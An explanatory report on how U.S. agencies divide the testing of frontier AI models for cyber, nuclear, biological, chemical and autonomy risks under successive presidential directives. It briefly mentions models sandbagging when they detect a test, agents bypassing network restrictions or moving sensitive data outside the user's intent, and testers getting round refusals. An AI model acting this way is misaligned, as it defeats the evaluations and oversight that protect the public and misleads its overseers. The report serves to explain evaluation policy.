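# How U.S. security and energy agencies evaluate AI risks together

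## What it takes for a government to test AI models for security risks

Several parts of the U.S. government test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone break into a computer network or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Testers need to know how to get a model's best performance, how to score the results and how far to trust the score. They also need to know which steps of an attack defeat most people who attempt them and what foreign states and criminal groups can already do unaided. Much of this knowledge about threats is secret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, specialises in testing models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories and several other bodies hold the secret knowledge, each in its own field.

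Most of this testing concerns *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Testers have to guess which models will qualify. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, described its method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025. It picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough early indicator, and acknowledged that this could miss a dangerous system. The institute also tests openly released models to see how capabilities spread, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research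 Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. If that estimate holds, capabilities that only a few companies control today will be available in freely downloadable models within about a year.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model, and it can measure three different things.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do for a user who wants dangerous help and knows how to ask for it. The cheapest method is a set of questions that software grades against experts' marking schemes. In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and a target. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model has to find a hidden item on a practice computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and may spend days doing so. An uplift study measures the model's help most directly, by comparing people who attempt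 a harmless stand-in task with the model to people who attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift studies are slow and hard to design, and AI Security Institute staff judged them impractical for every domain of concern.

All these methods can understate what a model can do, so a high score is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe. A test may miss an ability that would appear with a better prompt, some extra training, software that lets the model use other programs, or the removal of the developer's restrictions. The institute uses all of these techniques, but wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

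Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do, often called its *propensity*, including things nobody asked for. On 20 October 2026, NSA (2026) announced guidance, written with CAISI and other agencies, on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as bypassing network restrictions or moving sensitive data to systems where it does not belong. Behaviour also affects the other tests, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and underperform. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and the Singapore Consensus lists tests that work despite it among its research priorities.

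The third thing to measure is how well a model's safeguards hold, meaning the refusals and filters that block users from some of what it can do. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, tests both capability and safeguards. FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, reported that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. As for safeguards, models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Safeguards count for less in an open-weight model, because users can remove them fairly easily.

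### When testers get the model, and who may see the test

Pre-deployment testing happens before a developer releases a model, when a bad result can still change the release. It depends on the developer's cooperation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The paper proposes three levels of access, ranging from only sending inputs and reading outputs to inspecting the model's internals with comprehensive information about it.

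Time may be the tightest of these limits. The UK institute outlined three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier triggering the next. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Closer manual work takes another one to two weeks, and full red teaming with uplift studies can take several weeks more. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, offers a voluntary window of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. On the UK timings, which describe an ideal process rather than actual tests, testing a model that raised concerns at every tier could take longer than that.

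Post-deployment testing covers models already in use. It matters because a model's abilities can grow after release, when the developer connects it to new tools or outsiders find better ways of prompting it. It may also be the only chance to test an open-weight model from a foreign company. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's page on the centre, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before and after release.

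Tests also differ in who may see them. Staff don't need a security clearance to read the questions in an unclassified evaluation, and they can discuss the results with the developer or publish them. A classified evaluation can draw on secret intelligence or weapons information, but far fewer people can run it, check it or learn from it. CAISI is responsible for leading unclassified evaluations. The June 2026 order called for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities.

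### Why a public question set cannot settle the matter

Anyone can already test an AI model for dangerous knowledge. *FUSE* (2026), a paper that proposes a common framework for such tests, names two well-known public test sets, WMDP and GPQA. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, while GPQA uses expert-level questions as a proxy for skills that are harder to test. Both are cheap to run and let researchers compare models.

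The most familiar weakness of public AI tests is that their questions can end up in training data once the tests circulate widely. A model may then score well because it has already seen the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

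Working out what a score means is harder than keeping the questions private. *FUSE* points out that nobody can define a dangerous capability without a *threat model*, an account of who the attacker is and what that person is trying to do. Evaluators want to measure *uplift*, the help a model gives beyond what the user could manage without it. Researchers can estimate uplift for novices by recruiting some, but there is no such simple method for skilled attackers. Researchers have to know which steps are hard even for professionals, which solutions anyone can look up, and what real adversaries already have.

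In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a vulnerability, or flaw, in a piece of software and measures whether the model can develop a complete working exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. A model that does very well could give a criminal gang with no exploit writers the skill it lacks. A foreign intelligence service with many exploit writers might gain little beyond some speed, if its main difficulty is finding vulnerabilities or staying unnoticed once inside. Judging how much the model would help either one therefore requires information about the gang or the service as well as the benchmark score, and collecting that information is an intelligence agency's job. Testers also can't assume that a weak result in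 one part of cyber carries over to the rest, since the UK institute found that performance varied greatly across cyber domains.

Nuclear risks are even harder to test for. A model might answer graduate-level questions in nuclear physics almost perfectly and still give a weapons programme nothing it lacked, because much of that physics has been in textbooks for decades. Another model might score lower but offer, in the middle of a long conversation, one sound piece of advice on an engineering problem that has stalled real programmes. Only someone who knows how weapons work would recognise that the advice was important. That person would also struggle to write a fair test question about it, because the question itself could reveal where the difficulty lies.

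Evaluators often substitute proxies, harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. The resemblance has to be close enough, and the UK institute relies on domain experts to confirm that it is. The institute also found that detailed work on paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those paths and about the people who might take them.

Threat experts working alone could easily underestimate a model. A weapons scientist who types in a dozen questions and gets refusals and a few errors might conclude that the model is harmless, when a competent tester would have got round the refusals or let the model use other software to check its work. Testing therefore needs both threat expertise and skill in working with models, either in one organisation or in a group that can share both the model and the secrets.

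### Who knows what

CAISI's strengths are its testing staff and its direct contact with AI companies. According to its official description, it is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, can make voluntary agreements with developers, and is meant to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not collect intelligence or guard weapons secrets. Its parent agency sets standards and measures things, work that encourages careful methods but provides no special knowledge of adversaries. Under the same description, CAISI coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies when it develops and runs its tests.

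NSA mainly works on cybersecurity and foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting other countries' communications, so it can see what hostile hackers are doing in a way that CAISI can't. It set up the AI Security Center in 2023. NSA's director at the time, General Paul Nakasone, said the centre's work would include "leveraging foreign intelligence insights", as The Record reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The plan included evaluation methods from the start, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. But NSA's page on the centre describes its mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. That largely means protecting AI systems from attack. Working out what a commercial chatbot would do for an attacker is a related but different task, and the page doesn't mention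 biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons.

The Energy Department holds the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons, in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and those of its 17 national laboratories that design warheads. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, as the department announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The laboratories have scientists, large computing facilities and classified knowledge, but testing other organizations' models is a sideline for them. NNSA's main work is the nuclear stockpile and nonproliferation. In the same announcement, the department said it aims to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems with its laboratories, so it develops AI as well as testing it. The laboratories also lack NSA's insight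 into foreign hackers, and the government deals with AI companies mainly through CAISI.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, knows the systems that attackers target. It oversees the security of civilian federal networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure, and the June 2026 order directed it to get better defensive tools to organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That knowledge helps evaluators because an exploit matters more when the systems it works on are common and slow to repair. CISA does not collect foreign intelligence. The order gave it a role in designing the classified cyber benchmark but left the judgment on any particular model to NSA's director.

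No single agency does for biology and chemistry what NNSA does for nuclear weapons, and the expertise is spread across several departments. The National Institutes of Health, in the health department, have expertise in the biomedical research that someone misusing biology would draw on, but their purpose is curing disease. The Department of Defense (which has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025) studies chemical and biological agents to protect troops, and Homeland Security prepares for attacks on civilians. The 2024 memorandum asked the Energy Department to coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government, but did not put it in charge of them.

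The government's main attempt to bring these bodies together is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department with NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises together. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

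Name changes in this field can make older documents confusing. CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NSA's unit had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. MeriTalk, in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, reported that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the term implies nothing about how capable the models are.

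### Four questions that divide the proposals

Proposals for organising this work differ over whether CAISI, NSA or the Energy Department should lead. Much of the disagreement arises because their supporters answer four questions differently.

Agencies that test AI models have to work out how to share secrets. An evaluator who finds that a model reveals dangerous information has to tell the developer enough to fix the problem, but may not be allowed to explain what was wrong. Developers have secrets too, and the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

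A government has to decide what its tests should cover. The June 2026 order deals with cyber capabilities and leaves biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons to other arrangements. Because the order is voluntary, it may also miss developers who decline to take part. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in its response that the order does not settle which factors will determine whether a model is covered.

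CAISI has the contacts with developers, but its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). NSA and the laboratories are far larger, but their size helps with testing only if they can spare people from their main missions.

Outsiders cannot easily dispute a result from a benchmark they are not allowed to see, and NSA's director makes the final decision on that result. Tech Policy Press criticised this combination in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Unclassified work is not always open either. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on particular models. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked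 to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

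## What presidential directives have assigned to each agency

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, assigning nearly every kind of risk to a named agency and making CAISI responsible for bringing the results together. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) three days later. His public directives set up a detailed process for cyber capabilities but don't name anyone to lead testing for nuclear, biological or chemical risks.

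Directives like these give orders to agencies, but the testing they describe is voluntary for companies. Congress has to provide the money, and a later president can easily cancel the directives. Both memoranda also provide for classified annexes, so a comparison of the public texts may miss some assignments.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. CAISI was to lead unclassified pre-deployment testing for risks from cyber, biological and chemical threats and from "system autonomy". Its first tests had to check whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous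 models. The Energy Department was to lead both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear risks.

NSA was responsible for classified cyber testing. Its AI Security Center had to develop a fast, systematic way to test how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks, in coordination with CAISI.

NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, received much more detailed instructions. It had to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests. The tests could draw on *Restricted Data*, the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act controls separately from ordinary classified information. NNSA also needed automated tests, a way for experts to probe a model by hand, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into the facilities quickly and securely. Once it had a frontier model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish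 an initial evaluation. It had to test the model roughly as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance.

Biden named no single lead for classified tests of biological and chemical risks, but asked the Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI to write a roadmap in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, while the Energy Department would run a pilot project with facilities for the tests. The roadmap also had to address how testing whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen could make a government look as if it were developing a weapon itself.

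Two rules gave CAISI its central position. The first required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests to send CAISI the results within 30 days of finishing them, as far as the protections for classified information allowed. If NSA or NNSA found something serious in a classified test, it might therefore have to withhold the details from CAISI staff without the right clearance. The second rule made CAISI the main channel for telling a developer that an agency had concluded its model could significantly harm public safety, and for recommending a remedy.

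The main testing deadlines, counted from the date of the memorandum, were these:

| Due date | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop classified testing for offensive cyber capabilities |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy, through NNSA | Seek to develop testing for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | CAISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks for general capabilities |
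| 22 April 2025 | Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI | Write the roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 21 July 2025 | CAISI and Energy | Each send the president a first annual report on its evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy | Set up the pilot project for classified biological and chemical tests |

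Trump took office on 20 January 2025, a month before the earliest of these dates, so all the testing deadlines fell to his administration. He rescinded Executive Order 14110 that day, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Biden had written NSM-25 to carry out one section of that order, but Trump left the memorandum in force for another 16 months.

For most of the tasks, outsiders had no easy way to check whether an agency delivered on time. Some tasks were loosely worded. CAISI only had to "pursue" its tests of two models, and NNSA only had to "seek to develop" its capability. The annual reports went to the president through his national security adviser. NSA did not have to announce that its classified testing was ready, nor did the three agencies have to publish their roadmap. The guidance for developers was the main item that had to reach people outside the government.

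### Public danger and government use

Biden's memorandum also separated testing for public danger, which examines what a model could do in the hands of anyone with access to it, from testing for government use, which examines whether an agency can rely on the model for its own work. CAISI was responsible for testing for public danger. Section 3.3(d) stated that CAISI was not responsible for evaluating systems that the government might use for national security, and left that to whichever agency was considering buying them.

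The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model that makes too many mistakes for a military planner to depend on might still write working exploit code one time in ten, which is enough for a criminal who can keep trying. Another model might be dependable enough for the planner but give the criminal nothing he couldn't find with a search engine. This distinction is important for 2026 because Trump's two directives largely concern different kinds of test.

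### Executive Order 14409

The only public danger the executive order addresses is from cyber capabilities. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, requires Treasury, Defense (through NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) to develop a classified benchmarking process. The order doesn't explain why it lists Treasury first. It also puts Treasury in charge of a separate clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

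The order does not name CAISI, which had led the unclassified half of cyber testing under Biden. Its parent, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, alongside the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The Energy Department has no named role, although the three departments may bring in other agencies "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks includes Treasury and NIST only for the voluntary framework with developers and not for the benchmark work, but the order makes the same group of agencies responsible for both.

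The benchmarking process must produce a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. NIST is no longer among those to be consulted, and neither is Treasury, which helps build the benchmark.

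A threshold also differs from what Biden requested. He had asked NSA to assess how much misuse of a model could accelerate attacks, which is close to what evaluators call uplift. Sorting models by a benchmark cut-off is faster, but the order does not require anyone to estimate how much a covered model would help a particular kind of attacker.

A participating developer would first ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If NSA's director decides that it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public release may come some time after this limited early release. The developer could also offer the government a shorter period, such as a week. Because only covered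 models qualify for the access period, the benchmark test has to come before it, and the order sets aside no specific time for that test.

Testing under Biden was also voluntary. Trump's order goes further, because section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This gives developers limited protection, since it applies only to that section of the order. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

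The benchmark and the voluntary framework were both due on 1 August 2026. In July, the Congressional Research Service still said it was unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. On 27 August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that NSA had a key role in a new voluntary testing programme.

### NSPM-11

Three days after the executive order, Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum, NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it and the accompanying guidance. CAISI lost its presidential mandate as the main contact for developers and its right to see other agencies' results within 30 days. The Energy Department lost its instruction to test for nuclear and radiological risk, and the plan for classified biological and chemical tests lost its legal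 basis. Agencies keep their statutory powers, so NNSA may well continue testing models, but NSM-25 no longer requires it to do so or to report the results to the president every year.

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials but left out the Commerce and health departments, to which Biden had addressed his memorandum. An agency missing from the list may still have a role, since the NSA's director is also missing but received several tasks. However, the public text does not mention Commerce, NIST or CAISI anywhere.

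NSPM-11 is mainly meant to supply soldiers and intelligence officers with commercial AI, and its testing provisions serve that aim. The systems that agencies adopt must be reliable (they perform as required), robust (they keep performing in varied circumstances), steerable (people can shape their behaviour towards given objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct them). These criteria concern government use, so a model could meet all four and still be able to plan an attack on a water utility for anyone who bypassed its safeguards.

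The NSA director, acting for the Defense Department, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security work. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before they are published, which happens only "where appropriate". Trump did not ask NSA to use these methods to look for dangers to the public, though nothing would prevent it from doing so.

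The *AI test range*, a facility for trying out AI in national security uses, is further off and has no deadline for opening. The science adviser and the White House budget director had 90 days to write a roadmap for computing resources, working with the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence director and NSA. The roadmap should include a test range if money is available.

The joint data and model exchanges may be the most useful provision for evaluators. Within 120 days, the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence director and NSA's director had to start exchanges accessible from several separately secured networks. Moving a company's model onto a classified network is one of the practical problems Biden had told NNSA to solve. If the exchanges work, an NSA analyst and a weapons laboratory could use the same model without each arranging a transfer. However, the stated purpose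 of the exchanges is shared "mission applications". NSPM-11 does not require anyone to share test results, so it has no equivalent of the 30-day rule.

Besides its part in the roadmap and the exchanges, the Energy Department must use its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research, to develop AI for national security work. It advises on a strategy for AI risk management and on a planned reserve of outside AI experts. With the Defense Department, the intelligence director and NSA, it must form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, for instance against *distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of the original. These partnerships can include joint red-teaming, which is the closest the Energy Department's new duties come to evaluating a company's model. None of those duties concerns nuclear or radiological danger.

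The partnerships also make it less clear whom a company should talk to. Biden had pointed developers to one office for testing. NSPM-11 has four sets of officials approach companies, and they must coordinate "when practicable". CAISI's official description still lists it as industry's main contact for testing. These contacts have different purposes, at least formally, but a company that sets up a red-teaming exercise with NSA to protect its model may not see much difference between that and a test of the model's capabilities.

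Another provision could affect testing indirectly. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so NSA could keep testing a company's models after the Pentagon had dropped the company as a supplier. The testing is voluntary, however, and the company might not want to cooperate.

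Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz disagree in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* about how much all this changed. Nguyen, NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had routed frontier-model testing through NIST and that the new approach "brings testing in-house". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. Horowitz seems closer to the truth about testing for government use, since agencies were already responsible for it under Biden. Nguyen's phrase fits cyber better, where CAISI and NSA used to share the testing and NSA's director now makes the decision. For the remaining risks, Trump withdrew the 2024 assignments and has not publicly reassigned them.

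### Whether the agencies met Trump's deadlines

The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October. The 90-day items included a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The revision was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it, and NSA and the intelligence director do not appear to have published their testing methods.

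That is weak evidence that anyone missed a deadline. The methods only had to reach two White House officials by October, and the annex is classified, so the agencies could have finished both on time without the public knowing. There are signs of activity at NSA, which planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a new AI centre and to complete it in January 2027, according to a source cited in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). If that timetable is right, NSA's testing methods were due just as the reorganisation began.

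### Who leads on each risk

The table compares the lead agencies for testing models for dangers to the public. The September 2026 change in terminology does not affect the table, because agencies did not have to alter earlier presidential actions (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

| Risk area | Lead in October 2024 | Lead since June 2026 | What the public texts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
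| Cyber | CAISI for unclassified tests; NSA for classified tests | NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a benchmark from Treasury, NSA and CISA | Where the threshold lies; who leads unclassified tests |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, through NNSA | None named | Whether NNSA has a new assignment in the classified annex |
| Biological | CAISI for unclassified tests; no single lead for classified tests | None named | Who, if anyone, runs classified tests |
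| Chemical | CAISI for unclassified tests; no single lead for classified tests | None named | Who, if anyone, runs classified tests |
| Autonomy | CAISI | None named | Whether the cyber benchmark includes attacks that a model starts without instructions |

"None named" means that neither of the June 2026 directives publicly names a lead, though agencies may still be testing. The Commerce Department's official description of CAISI still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, but it carries less weight with NSA or the Energy Department than an instruction from the president. The new Super Intelligence Force is looking at biosecurity threats among many other subjects, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

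The gap is most surprising for nuclear risk, which had the clearest assignment in 2024. Trump may have restored that assignment in the classified annex, since testing AI for nuclear risks involves some of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Or the drafters, whose subject was military and intelligence use of AI, may have cancelled it with the rest of NSM-25 without considering a replacement. The public texts are consistent with both explanations.

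"Autonomy" has two meanings in these documents. The Pentagon directive that Trump wants revised governs the military's own autonomous weapons, whereas Biden had asked CAISI to examine whether a commercial model might act dangerously without being told to. The closest work to Biden's request in 2026 is the October guidance that CAISI wrote with NSA and CISA on AI agents that act outside the user's intent. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it consists of ten voluntary practices, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. CAISI and NSA can evidently still work together on autonomy without a presidential assignment, but the guidance advises companies on their own incidents and doesn't assign any agency to test models for this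 risk.

The agencies' public statements on cyber have begun to follow the new division of labour. In early December 2026, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that progress in AI was not yet putting encryption at risk on a wide scale (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). All three help decide which models are covered under the executive order. NIST, which sets the government's civilian encryption standards, did not sign the statement.

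## The case for a civilian centre that coordinates the other agencies

Some people still want CAISI to lead, even though it lost its presidential mandate in June 2026. Under their approach, the civilian office would deal with the AI companies, run the tests, and call in experts from NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies when needed. Those agencies could contribute their judgment without revealing their secrets.

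OpenAI wants the government to strengthen CAISI as its "primary institution for frontier AI safety". It published this proposal in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on 3 June, the day after Trump let NSA's director decide which models count as covered. Brookings' earlier essay *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the administration and Congress to continue the technical work of CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body, "CAISI+", which would also coordinate the government's response to an AI crisis.

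### Why supporters want a civilian lead

One argument for a civilian centre is that it is more convenient for developers. A developer with a new model might otherwise have to satisfy NSA about cyberattacks, the Energy Department about nuclear weapons and several other bodies about biology. Each could ask for its own contract, model access and security arrangements. If CAISI is the single contact, the developer negotiates once and the agencies share the access. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, made a similar argument in 2024, when she said the office would lead by "centralizing" expertise from across the government, according to NIST.

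Supporters also treat measurement as a skill of its own. Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Small choices in a test can change the score. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, the model scored 5-10% lower on mathematics problems without a prompt that its developer had supplied (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Experts on nuclear weapons or foreign hackers have no particular reason to know about these effects. NIST has published guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models, and CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate AI systems before purchase.

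A civilian centre can publish much of what it finds. Companies deciding whether to use a Chinese model can read the results, and researchers elsewhere can repeat the public parts of the tests. This only helps if officials choose to publish, and by August 2026 CAISI had stopped releasing reports on particular models.

The argument about suspicion is harder to assess. The NSA spies on foreign networks, so it has uses for unfixed software flaws, and a developer might hesitate to give it a model that is good at finding them. CAISI has no intelligence mission and no such conflict, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has power over companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the department formally made the decision to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. A developer could reasonably worry that a bad test result at CAISI would get its own model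 blocked.

Separating measurement from decisions may be a better reason to prefer a civilian tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes the June order for letting NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If CAISI measured the models, NSA would have to explain any decision that departed from CAISI's results.

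OpenAI has commercial reasons to support a centre with limited powers, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that the company wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but not to approve or block their release. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. It would therefore face one federal tester with no veto instead of several state regulators.

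### How a test works

A test starts when the developer signs a voluntary memorandum of understanding that covers joint research and testing before and after release. Microsoft, for example, said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures for probing models for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse them.

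The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often with some or all of its safeguards removed. CAISI distinguishes "system-level" safeguards, which surround the model and include filters that detect dangerous requests, from "model-level" safeguards, which are the refusals the model learned in training. When CAISI measured the capability of the American models in its GLM-5.2 report, it switched off the system-level safeguards but left the model-level ones in place. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do for someone who removed both. CAISI measured safeguards separately, using the public versions of the models.

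CAISI's staff run the tests. In agent tasks, they give each model the same basic software for using tools and the same limit on how long it can work, such as 300 messages for each attempt to write an exploit. Without a common limit, a model could look more capable just because it had worked for longer.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's testing and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The taskforce is CAISI's main way to get knowledge it lacks. Its founding members in November 2024 came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. They included NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. In May 2026, NIST put the total at more than 10 agencies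 but did not name the new members. The taskforce covers cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. CAISI therefore has a forum for the risks that Trump's June directives left without a public lead.

Finally, CAISI reports back to the developer, which decides what to change. For example, OpenAI said its work with NIST yielded insights about two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Such feedback is easy to act on because developers want to fix flaws in their products. They would be much less receptive to a finding that a model is too capable to release, and CAISI cannot require a delay.

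### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though this leaves out Meta.

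Anthropic's caution about its Mythos model helped bring this about. After the company announced that the model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws, the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". That provision could allow a weapons laboratory to test a company's model against secret information under an agreement CAISI had already negotiated. NIST gave no example of such a test.

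In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot of work for a small office. But the number includes testing both before and after release, and CAISI didn't list the models, explain how thorough each evaluation was, or say how often a developer changed something as a result.

Outsiders soon had even less information. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website by 11 May. The department did not immediately explain why. The report does not suggest that the agreements themselves had ended.

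### What three published evaluations could show

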